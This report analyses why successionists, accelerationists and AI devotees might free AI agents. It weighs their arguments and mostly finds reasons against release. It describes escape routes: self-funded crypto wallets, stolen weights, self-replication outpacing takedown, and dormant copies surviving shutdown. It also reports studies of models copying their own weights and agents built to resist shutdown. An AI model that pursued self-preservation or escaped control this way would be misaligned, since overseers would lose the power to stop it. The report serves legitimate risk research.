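# Accelerationist, successionist and AI-devotional convictions as reasons to free AI agents

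## What freeing an AI agent means and who might want to do it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent told to sell a product might write the web page, place the advertisements, answer customers' e-mails and change the price without anyone approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". An ordinary agent still has a person or company that started it, pays for it and can switch it off.

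Freeing an agent means deliberately giving up the power to direct or stop it, or taking that power from others who hold it. This report is about people who want an agent to be free, whereas most writing on how people could lose control of AI concerns accidents, or AI systems that resist control for reasons of their own. Some people think AI should inherit the future, some think nothing should slow its growth, and some revere AI systems or feel bound to rescue them. Any of these convictions might give a person a reason to free an agent, but whether anyone has acted on one is a separate question.

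### What an agent needs to keep running

An AI agent runs on a model, a trained program that reads text and produces text or decisions. A model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers fixed during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without asking its maker. The companies behind the strongest commercial models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers send requests and receive answers without ever getting the weights. But anyone may download and run an open-weight model. In an agent, ordinary software called scaffolding connects the model to tools such as a browser or a payment service.

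An agent without an owner would need a copy of some model's weights, or paid access to a model on someone else's servers. It would need computers, usually rented, and money to pay for them. It would also need accounts, because hosting firms, banks and websites require registration and often proof of a legal identity. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines a capability threshold that covers most of these needs. An agent meets it if it can earn money, turn money into computing power, and install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines. The threshold deliberately excludes the ability to steal the weights from the developer, because somebody may already have leaked or stolen them. A human helper could leak or steal them for the agent.

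In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over a given period at least equals its costs, E(R) ≥ C, where C includes model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. A cryptocurrency wallet removes the need for a bank's approval, because whoever holds the secret key controls the funds. Some sellers of model access and computing already accept cryptocurrency. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that fully met their definition, and they thought earning steadily was the hard part.

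An agent would also have to survive the loss of any one server, which means copying itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied the code and weights presented to it as its own to new servers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they could assess point in opposite directions. Their assessment covers systems available up to mid-2025, which they say are a generation behind.

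All of these judgements concern an agent working alone. A person who wants it to survive can open the account, pass the identity check, pay the first bills and copy the files by hand. We can therefore infer rather little from an unaided agent's limits about what it could do with a devoted helper.

### The scale of empowerment

A believer can do many things for AI short of freeing an agent, and these acts differ in what other people can still stop. The scale of empowerment sorts them into six steps.

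1. Arguing for AI's freedom. Nothing changes in any machine. Owners and developers keep every switch they had, and the argument has effects only if it persuades someone who controls a system.

2. Funding or building more capable AI. The builder still holds the weights and pays for the computers. Ending an agent at this stage is trivial, as Qu and colleagues put it, because the operator can stop the process or revoke its credentials. What grows is the consequence of any later release.

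3. Changing the law in AI's favour. The off switch still works, but an owner might lose the right to use it. Legislatures can repeal such laws, and courts can act against an agent's property if the law has left them the means. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sketch a fictional future in which robots win legal rights, some countries forbid owning intelligent ones as a form of slavery, and humans end up as a powerless minority although nobody meant them harm.

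4. Giving an agent money and accounts. The agent can now buy its own computing. A wallet does not make it independent, however. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two technologies, separates the intelligence of an agent from its "execution autonomy", meaning whether anyone can halt it, and points out that operators may still shut down the model or the servers however full the wallet is.

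5. Giving up the means to stop it. The owner hands over the keys, keeps no override and walks away. Hosting firms and model providers can still cut the agent off if they find it. That gets harder once it can copy itself: in the terms of Qu and colleagues, a line of copies persists when new ones start up faster than others can take them down.

6. Taking weights without permission and running them. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, and the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers no longer apply. The person who runs the copy can still stop it, and the authorities can seize the machines if they know where to look.

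Only the last two steps free an agent in the strict sense. People who give up the means to stop an agent surrender their own power over it, while those who take its weights remove somebody else's. A thief who runs a stolen model but can still shut it down has changed who controls it without making it independent. To release it fully, the thief would also have to give up the means to stop it. A law that forbade owners to shut an agent down would have nearly the same result, but more slowly.

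Publishing open weights is hard to place on the scale because the publisher can never recall the model, but the weights do nothing until someone runs them, and whoever runs a copy can shut it down. A higher number on the scale also doesn't always mean more danger. For example, stealing a model of modest ability may be less dangerous than lawfully investing in a very capable one.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what a capable agent would still depend on if it got beyond the control of every owner and provider: data centres, networks, power, factories and, for physical work, robots. People could attack each of these, but the stronger responses would do more damage. The milder ones isolate particular machines. The middle ones shut down networks and deny the system computing power, and the harshest cut off electricity and accept catastrophic side effects,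 including the failure of life-support equipment. Even then, dormant copies might survive on scattered devices and restart when the power returned. In practice, the lower steps of the scale differ from the upper ones because an owner's switch does no harm, while the emergency measures harm everyone.

### Three convictions, and some other motives

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the term "free agents" for AI systems that pursue their own goals without a defined role or explicit instructions. It reports that no true free agents existed in January 2026 and predicts that there will be relatively few "absent a clear justification" for building them. People who hold one of the following convictions might see it as such a justification.

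Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Successionists disagree about which AIs would qualify. Daniel Faggella, who writes about intelligence after humanity, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer it to decide the future of life. A successionist who takes that condition seriously has a reason to keep today's agents under control, since they may not be worthy. Someone who thinks any greater intelligence has a better claim than humans to decide the future lacks that reason.

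Accelerationism began as the idea that the way out of the problems created by capitalism and modernity is to intensify both. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) traces the Silicon Valley version, effective accelerationism or e/acc, back to this idea. E/acc is a movement begun in 2022 that wants technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible. It mainly demands that developers be free from regulators. A company could have that freedom and still own its agents outright and switch them off whenever they stop making money, so a supporter of e/acc would need a further belief about the agents themselves to conclude that they should be freed.

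AI devotion treats an AI system as divine, as a spiritual authority or as an object of worship. The system may not exist yet, or it may be a persona, the stable character with a name and a history that a chatbot can take on in long conversations. Some users don't worship the persona but come to think of it as a friend or a captive and want to help it. Someone devoted to a future god has nothing in particular to release today. A user attached to a persona has something specific to save, but knows it only as a character in a conversation, and the weights behind it are usually on a company's servers.

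People also have reasons to give up some control over an agent that involve none of these beliefs. The most common is probably profit, and an agent's financial arrangements can hint at whether that is the motive. Qu and colleagues describe a shared wallet, from which the developer can withdraw funds, and a "taxation" model, in which the agent passes on part of its surplus. Both let the developer receive money from the agent, and Qu and colleagues expect both to appear earlier than agents with fully independent wallets, which leave the developer with neither income nor control. These arrangements are an imperfect clue, because a profit-seeker might also want an agent to have some independence. The paper argues that an agent no single platform can shut off may earn more in the long run.

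Someone bent on destruction, unlike a believer, wants the agent's freedom as a means, and a controllable weapon would often serve them better. Artists and experimenters are harder to tell from believers, because a person who releases an agent to see what it will do, or to make a work of art out of it, may give it an independent wallet and no override, just as a successionist would. An observer can tell them apart only by what they say and write about their purpose, and one person may have several motives. Qu and colleagues warn that legal risk may do little to deter people moved by "experimentation, ideology, or malicious intent", particularly when an agent costs little to deploy.

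### How the risk literature came to name the motive

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an early and influential paper on the subject, discusses "unleashing AI agents" in its chapter on malicious use. It says that many groups might want to release AIs or have them displace humanity. It names accelerationism as an ideology that could pose a "unique threat" and calls the sentiment alarmingly common among leading researchers and executives. It also predicts that well-meaning people will grow attached to chatbots and demand autonomy for them, and treats this as a separate motive from wanting to do harm.

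The passage offers two kinds of evidence. The first is a set of quotations from people, including the Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who see AI as humanity's heir. These show that eminent people hold successionist views, but none of the quotations proposes releasing an agent. They also fit the label "accelerationist" poorly, because they are about who should inherit the world, while the passage defines accelerationism in terms of speed and the absence of restrictions. The second is a single case, ChaosGPT. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and set it to work as an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity" and "attain immortality". The agent gathered material on nuclear weapons, posted some tweets and achieved nothing. Its instructions suggest malice or a stunt, and the passage attributes no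 successionist or devotional belief to whoever wrote them.

Two years later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) was more specific about who might be responsible. It was concerned with agents that have a goal of staying in operation and therefore a reason to avoid shutdown. Some operators might deploy one deliberately because they misjudge the danger, or because they accept it for the sake of profit or harm. For people who would like to see superintelligent machines replace humanity, release "may in fact be desirable". The paper also lists empathy as a motive, since people readily see consciousness in agents, and some may build in a drive for self-preservation simply to have a more human-like companion. The analysis is more precise than that of the 2023 overview, but the paper cites only that overview for the wish to see humanity replaced,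 so the claim still rests on the same handful of quotations.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a single individual who unleashes "a capable, unsafeguarded AI agent" is enough to cause a loss of control, though they name no conviction that might motivate it. If they are right, it hardly matters that believers are few or that most of them are harmless. But that individual would need to get hold of an agent strong enough to survive and spread, and the only example the paper gives here is again ChaosGPT, which it describes as impotent. A table elsewhere in the document lists "ideological leaks" next to insider threats among the hard problems of information security. This suggests that one believer could matter most inside a laboratory, with access to the weights.

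In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they ask how humanity as a whole might lose it. One way is to give it up willingly. Here they explicitly name "AI successionists", citing Faggella among the more nuanced, and Way of the Future, an early attempt at a religion of AI. They warn that an ideology urging humanity to hand its goal-setting to AIs "may soon gain traction". They are concerned with a slow change in what large numbers of people want, which belongs with arguing and law-making on the scale of empowerment, far from one person with a stolen file. Their evidence is that these ideas exist, and they cite no one who has released an agent because of them.

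Other recent work leaves out people who would free an AI on purpose. Gruetzemacher divides the incidents that people could still contain into accidental ones and adversarial ones, where the adversary is the AI itself. Uuk and colleagues' October 2026 review of the evidence covers only loss of control that no human intended. The 19 studies in the review test what AI systems can do or tend to do, so a record of what believers have done has to come from court files, news reports and the believers' own writings.

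## The case for letting AI succeed humanity, and what it implies about release

Roboticists and computer scientists developed successionism from the 1980s onwards, before any machine could have done much if freed. They often moved between predicting that AI will replace humanity and approving of it. Approving of the replacement might give someone a reason to release an AI agent, depending on what exactly they approve of, but merely predicting it does not.

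### From Moravec to Faggella

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early case for succession in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He treated culture, which is stored in brains, libraries and computers, as a second line of inheritance alongside genes. He argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from machine to machine without biological humans. He wrote that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would then have usurped it. He didn't mean this as a warning, and Elon University's *Superhumanism* quotes him as saying that robots will be a continuation of us and no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

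His plan for the transition gives machines much less freedom than this suggests. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) already used the phrase "worthy successor" and expected robots to surpass people in mind and body within about fifty years, but only humans would vote on Earth. Fully automated companies would do the work, and voters would tax them to pay everyone a pension. The law would be part of the machines' motivations, including clauses that made law-abiding companies suppress outlaws. Moravec saw little reason for qualms about keeping very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role. He thought superintelligence that grew without limits was "too dangerous for Earth" and belonged in space. Humans who wanted to become such beings would have to renounce their legal standing as humans, accept a severance payment and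 leave the planet.

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains at laboratories in Brussels and later in Xiamen, China, predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines, or "artilects" (short for artificial intellects). "Cosmists", who want to build them, would fight "Terrans", who don't, and billions of people would die. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) judged a single artilect to be worth a trillion trillion trillion human beings, and the loss of humanity to be a smaller tragedy than never building one. The same essay says that humanity should nevertheless have the chance to stop the artilects. De Garis also remarked that a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work.

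The enormous number seems to come from computing speed. De Garis's 2008 paper *The Artilect War* multiplies the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 bits per second per connection to get 10¹⁶ bits per second. An asteroid-sized computer that stored one bit on each atom might reach 10⁵², which is 10³⁶ (a trillion trillion trillion) times as fast. If so, the figure depends on the assumption that moral worth is proportional to processing speed, which neither text defends.

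The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, during an argument at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a press report of the exchange, and "specieist" has become the debate's best-known word. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, cited in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, describes Page's view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. These accounts are second-hand, so Page's exact reasoning is uncertain.

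Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, has explained his views at much greater length. He received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in March 2025. In a 2015 talk he asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In a 2022 keynote for Amii, a research institute in Alberta, he said the field should aim to understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, more intelligent beings. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton suggested at a 2023 session in Toronto that society might treat some AIs as citizens instead of tools. In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) presented AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urged people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

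Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has turned the idea into a series of podcasts and meetings. Unlike Sutton, he holds that a successor must meet a standard to be "worthy." In the episode *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he interviewed the British cosmologist Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence. The title makes stepping aside conditional on consciousness, the sort of requirement that separates this branch of successionism from views that welcome any successor.

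### The argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton set out a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

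He concludes from these that power will pass to AIs or AI-augmented humans. De Garis gives further grounds for the third step: curiosity is part of human nature, the robot industry will grow too large to stop, and no army can risk letting a rival get ahead.

So far this is a forecast, and Sutton says the outcome could be good or bad. It implies that people should not resist only if resistance does harm, a premise Sutton adds when he talks about politics. In a talk at the National University of Singapore, reported by NUS News, he said that many calls for safety are "really calls for centralised control", and that the central authorities might abuse their power. He prefers decentralised cooperation, among people and among AIs.

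The fourth step is the most doubtful, as Moravec's own scheme shows. His voters are far less intelligent than the machines they tax, but they stay in charge because people decided what the machines would want. Intelligence leads to power if the intelligent party seeks power and nobody has arranged to prevent it. Sutton could answer by going back to his first step: with no authority over the whole world, someone will build machines without such restraints, and those machines will outcompete the rest. Moravec partly concedes this, since the unregulated machines in his solar system develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". This reply is serious, but it replaces a general law about intelligence with a guess about how well people will coordinate, which people can influence. According to Rifat, the Toronto panellists largely agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that individual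 decisions can be consequential.

Patel accepted all four steps but remained uneasy. He compared the situation to Russia in the 1900s, when a person might have agreed that the tsar was ruling badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Even if succession is certain in the long run, its timing, its terms and the identity of the successor could still be undecided.

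If power will pass to AI anyway, freeing an agent now is unnecessary. A release can only affect when this happens and which system benefits, and none of the argument's four steps favours an earlier date or a particular system. Someone who thinks speed is good in itself holds an additional belief, closer to accelerationism. The belief that succession is inevitable can still do some harm as an excuse, because anyone who wants to release an agent for another reason can say that somebody else would have done it sooner or later, and feel less responsible for the result.

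### The argument that better minds should inherit

Page's accusation of speciesism depends on a different line of thought, which one can reconstruct in three premises.

1. What gives a being moral worth is its mind, for instance its capacity for experience. Its species and the material of its body do not matter in themselves.
2. AIs could have minds of greater worth than human minds, or many more minds of equal worth.
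3. The future should go to whichever beings would realise the most worth in it.

If all three hold, humanity should make way for such AIs, even if that means its own extinction. Sutton accepts something close to this. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which he says there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". He thinks humanity's disappearance would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

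The philosopher Derek Shiller defended deliberately replacing humanity in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires only a modest sacrifice, and that replacing humanity with artificial creatures that lead better lives might be one way to do this. He assumed that engineers could choose the creatures' physical and psychological traits. Lavazza and Vilaça take a more limited position in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction, and they consider an artificial successor only if a disaster such as climate change or an incurable virus has brought humanity close to extinction.

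Alexander's essay raises the best-known doubts about the second premise. He describes two futures. In one, AIs and cyborgs spread through the galaxy with their own art, politics and philosophy and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine with the single goal of making paperclips kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. Both count as replacement by a more powerful intelligence, so power can't be what makes a successor acceptable. Astral Codex Ten then names features that would make a difference:

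- Consciousness. It may come with any sufficiently advanced information processing, or it may belong to only a small subset of systems. If the successors lacked it, the loss might be total.
- Individuality. Alexander would find it easier to accept many distinct AIs than a single hive mind. Current AI runs as millions of instances, but he isn't sure that a crowd of them would resemble a nation.
- Art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any machine with a goal has a use for physics. Music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a developer who optimised an AI ruthlessly for one task might remove anything like it.

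He also thinks humans and AIs won't merge by default, though a merger would make the choice between them less stark. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. In chess, teams of a grandmaster and a computer beat computers alone for about ten years, after which the human no longer added anything.

A successionist can accept all of this. Faggella's word "worthy" allows for such a list, and if we could choose our successors' traits, as Shiller assumes, designers could satisfy it. But the second premise then describes systems that someone still has to build deliberately and be able to recognise. We would have no particular reason to expect these qualities in a system built only as a tool and pursuing a goal its makers had specified badly. Alexander concludes that making a successor to be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with decisions about humanity's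 fate.

Even if the AIs satisfied every condition, many people would still prefer their own kind. Alexander defends this preference with a thought experiment in which a fleet of more advanced aliens is coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious, with their own hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want to use a trick that could defeat them. He says calling this speciesist would be like calling a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out the Native Americans.

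Some AI researchers still see the preference as a bias. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who does not speak for the company, told the *Journal* essayist that he often hears at researchers' gatherings that people "favor people over AI" because of a mental contagion. Slashdot also quotes him reporting an idea he called crazy, that having children makes people too committed to the human species. A more careful successionist would reply that the alien case shows only that killing is wrong, not that humans should have the future if the alternative harms nobody, for example if people gradually choose to have fewer children. Alexander largely accepts this distinction. His objection rests on rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

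Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) objects to comparing the worth of humans and AIs at all. It argues that value is always value to someone, and that there is no cosmic vantage point from which to rank the two. A successionist can reply that AIs with good lives would value those lives themselves, which is enough for something of value to exist. The objection is stronger against the third premise, which requires adding up the value to AIs and the value to humans and giving the future to the side with the larger sum. Someone who rejects that kind of addition can agree that AI lives matter and still deny that this obliges humans to disappear.

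The Vox article defends humanity without insisting that it stay as it is, and cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the idea of fixed human traits "the naive version of humanism". In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor describes humans as beings who have to make and remake themselves, and compares present AI systems to mirrors that reflect what people have already recorded. Her humanism therefore allows people to change a great deal, as long as they make the changes themselves. Successionists may answer that creating a successor is the boldest case of humans remaking themselves. That answer works only if someone who values human self-direction could see permanently giving it up as a way of exercising it.

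The argument from worth is a reason to delay releasing an AI system, since an inferior one might otherwise succeed humanity first. Shiller's version also requires careful engineering, which a person gives up by releasing a system before it is finished.

De Garis's numbers don't override this caution, because they don't show whether a release would raise or lower the chance of an artilect. If one artilect is worth 10³⁶ people and about 8 × 10⁹ people are alive, a release that killed everyone would look worthwhile if it raised that chance by more than about 1 in 10²⁶, so almost any increase would be enough. But lowering the chance by the same amount would lose just as much expected value, so it is very important to know which effect is larger. De Garis thought that artilects would probably come anyway, which leaves little room for a release to raise the chance. An agent that caused a disaster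 might lower it by frightening governments into banning the research, or by using up resources that a better system would have needed.

### The argument that AIs are like children

Sutton's other argument starts from the relationship between makers and what they make. "When you have a child," he asked the *Journal* essayist, "would you want a button" to turn it off if it did the wrong thing? Slashdot quotes his complaint that discussions of AI simply assume we want to be able to control it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

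1. Advanced AIs are humanity's offspring, because people made them and they carry on what people began.
2. Parents may guide their children but may not keep lasting control over them, let alone a power to end their lives.
3. No difference between advanced AIs and children justifies treating them differently in this respect.

It would follow that keeping advanced AIs under permanent control is wrong. Sutton made a similar point in the Toronto session, saying that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. He also thought that society could give such systems freedom without demanding perfect agreement, since humans with different aims already live together.

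Patel objected that kinship does not make a successor safe or good. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone would be reluctant to hand over power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazis. Parents who don't plan their children's careers still try to raise them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and Patel wanted developers to do the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that people can still give their children a good education. Patel's argument seems stronger here, because the analogy with children counts in favour of shaping AIs before releasing them.

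The third premise has a further weakness. Grown children are free of their parents but remain subject to the law, and other adults can arrest or sue them. An agent that no person could stop would have more freedom than any adult citizen. Sutton's own comparison with citizens points towards new laws and institutions that would give AIs both rights and duties, and these are for legislatures to create.

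Moravec, who also called robots our children, saw nothing wrong with keeping them in bondage. Enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because humans inherit needs that make them rebel, whereas a robot could be built without such needs. One objection is that a being designed to enjoy serving has suffered a worse wrong than an unwilling slave, since its makers have taken away even the wish to be free. Philosophers disagree about this, but even if the objection is right, the remedy is to stop designing such beings. Releasing one that has no wish to leave would do it no obvious good.

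This argument does bear directly on release, because it treats control itself as a wrong that grows with each further day of control, and it doesn't assume that AI will become free anyway. It also doesn't require the AI to be better than humans, just as a child doesn't have to be better than its parents to deserve independence.

Sutton nevertheless limits it. At Toronto he excluded systems such as self-driving vehicles. In his 2026 talk he distinguished today's AI, which learns from human data, from a much more powerful future AI that will learn continually from its own experience. It is therefore unclear whether he would count any current model among the offspring. He also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and a secret release would impose it on everyone the agent later affected.

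The two versions of the argument also differ in what they would permit. Parents who let go of their own child give up their own control, the fifth step on the scale of empowerment, but the analogy does not justify taking another family's child. Many people, however, admire those who helped slaves escape from their legal owners, so someone who sincerely thinks of a commercial model as a slave could regard stealing its weights, the sixth step, as a rescue.

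### A successionist with a copy of a current model

If a stranger offered a convinced successionist the leaked weights of a current commercial model, rented servers and a cryptocurrency wallet with enough to cover a few months' costs, they would only have to start the agent, delete the keys and walk away.

The leading successionists' own writings mostly give reasons against releasing an agent. Under Moravec's scheme for Earth, the agent would be a rogue that law-abiding machines had a duty to suppress. De Garis wanted humanity to have the chance to decide about artilects, and a secret release would take away some of that choice. Someone who follows Faggella would have to ask whether this system is a worthy successor. Skill in mathematics or programming does not settle that, since the question also concerns experience and moral value. This person would lose little by waiting, because the files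 will still be there next year, when better models and perhaps better tests will exist. If the agent were released and copied itself, nobody may be able to call it back.

Sutton's remarks could support either accepting or refusing the offer, which would remove the off button he dislikes but also impose a change on people who had not agreed to it. Page's reported position comes closest to acceptance. In the *Journal* essay's retelling, he wanted to leave digital minds "off the leash and let the best minds win". A literal reader could conclude that people should release any agent and let competition sort the good from the bad. But the conversation was about the rise of digital minds in general, and a defender of Page could take the leash to mean regulation of the companies that build them.

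To accept the offer on successionist grounds, a person would need several further beliefs. They would have to believe either that this particular model already has interests that control violates, or that competition will select the better mind whatever this model is like. They would have to think this matters more than the danger to other people, who have had no say. They would also have to believe that release helps the agent, but a copy with a few months' money and no reliable way to earn more may stop running when it can't pay for its servers. Just as a parent doesn't make a child independent by leaving it at a bus station with some cash, releasing the agent this way wouldn't give it the kind of independence that Sutton's comparison could support.

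The stranger isn't really necessary, because anyone with suitable hardware can already set up an open-weight model in this way. The leak matters to someone who thinks the commercial model in particular is worthy or captive. Successionists who care about AI in general could act without breaking into anything, but their arguments still give most of them reasons to hold back.

### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

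In June 2025 Faggella hosted about 100 people at a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge for a symposium called "Worthy Successor". The guests included AI researchers, philosophers and technologists, according to the opening of a *WIRED* report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella's invitation to the *WIRED* journalist said the event was about "posthuman transition" and not about an AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* reports that he boasted on LinkedIn of founders whose companies were worth between $100 million and $5 billion. He said he held the event because the big laboratories know that advanced AI is likely to end humanity, but their incentives do not permit them to talk about it.

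A second, invitation-only symposium followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's reporter attended on condition of naming only the keynote speakers. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that help shape US government AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who also spoke, argued that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for coming to a room where most people disagreed with him.

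Some of the guests were transhumanists, who hope that people will use technology to change themselves and live on in another form. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that are not human at all. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" the prospect of no humans surviving. He reasoned that AIs have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

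One guest, a biologist, did propose release. He wanted to have AI work out how best to merge with humans and then to "take it off the leash", so that it would control its own evolution and, by extension, ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through the transformation. He hoped for this at some later stage of technology, after the merger. Faggella's invitation and the flame speech more modestly called for people in the field to discuss openly what should come after humanity and to let that discussion guide what they build. On the scale of empowerment, both count as argument, though their audience was already taking the second step by funding and building more capable AI.

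The guest list is more worrying than the programme because some guests work at companies that hold the weights of leading models, and at least one of these guests was at ease with human extinction. But he could be content with that outcome and do nothing to bring it about, and his remark on the balcony is not evidence that he would break his employer's rules.

### Successionism as a relief from distress

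Some opponents of successionism think it spreads because it comforts people who build AI. Many of these people believe both that their work is good and that it might kill everyone, and the conflict causes discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. They can reduce it by resigning or by deciding that the danger is unreal. Successionism gives them a third option, which is to think AI is just as likely to replace humanity but see this as the next stage of the universe, which they helped bring about. On this account, such ideas tend to spread whether or not they are true, because they let people keep their jobs, their forecasts and a good opinion of themselves.

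Parts of Sutton's interview fit the account well. He told Patel that he encourages people to "think positively" about succession. He said it feels to him like a choice whether to take pride in AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them, though he wondered how it could be a choice when people feel so strongly about it. People often come to terms with death similarly, by treating it as natural or as what gives life meaning.

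The psychological explanation of successionism fits de Garis badly. Believing that an artilect would be worth more than all of humanity brought de Garis no peace of mind, and the 2001 essay describes a long-term prospect that "terrifies me and keeps me awake at night". The explanation is also too easy to apply. Worry about AI could equally be put down to the enjoyment of possessing a secret of the highest importance, and neither explanation settles whether the belief is correct. Those who favour the psychological explanation reply that successionism is unusual because it helps nobody to predict events or solve practical problems, so its popularity needs some other cause. That may explain part of its appeal, but it does not answer the argument about minds and species, which a person could accept after honest reflection and with considerable regret.

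If the account is right even for some believers, their belief comforts them by letting them carry on as before with a clear conscience. Setting an agent loose would put them in legal danger and make them personally responsible for whatever it did, which would bring back much of the distress that the belief had removed.

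## Effective accelerationism and whether it calls for free AI

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) care less than successionists about who should inherit the future, and more about how fast it arrives and who is trying to slow it down. Some of their slogans still sound like calls to set machines loose. In June 2022 one of the founders told people to "help unleash the beast, or get out of the way", in a tweet that Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces. The beast is presumably AI, but in the rest of the tweet the founder complains about "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers, which is a grievance of the engineers who build AI.

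### How the movement began

The tweet that launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022 came from Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and posted as "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos's name. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the tweet, which called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and reports that several users responded by asking what it was. Verdon met the other founders in Twitter's live audio chats. In one of these, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalls that they talked about the meaning of life and "started ripping on EAs and AI safety". EAs are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of whom fear advanced AI. The name "effective accelerationism" is a retort to "effective altruism".

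Effective accelerationism (e/acc) takes the second half of its name from an older accelerationism, which draws on the British philosopher Nick Land and had its own "brief age of manifestos" (e-flux, 2025). Some veterans of the older movement were unimpressed by e/acc. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) mocks it as "a centrist accelerationism".

A user called swarthy published the first e/acc post, a list of ten points, on 31 May 2022. It says that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve the light of consciousness. It treats technology and markets as a single force, "technocapital", that nobody can stop. A later point says in capital letters that humans have agency right now and can affect what happens. Both claims can be true if people can influence the speed and direction of the change but can't prevent it, and most later e/acc writers seem to assume this.

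Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which celebrates a "techno-capital machine" of markets and invention. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a critical essay, objects that Andreessen likens putting guardrails on AI to murder. He reasoned that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI would have prevented. The manifesto also calls the techno-capital machine pro-human and declares that "all the machines work for us", which is not a call to free them.

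### From thermodynamics to a duty to grow

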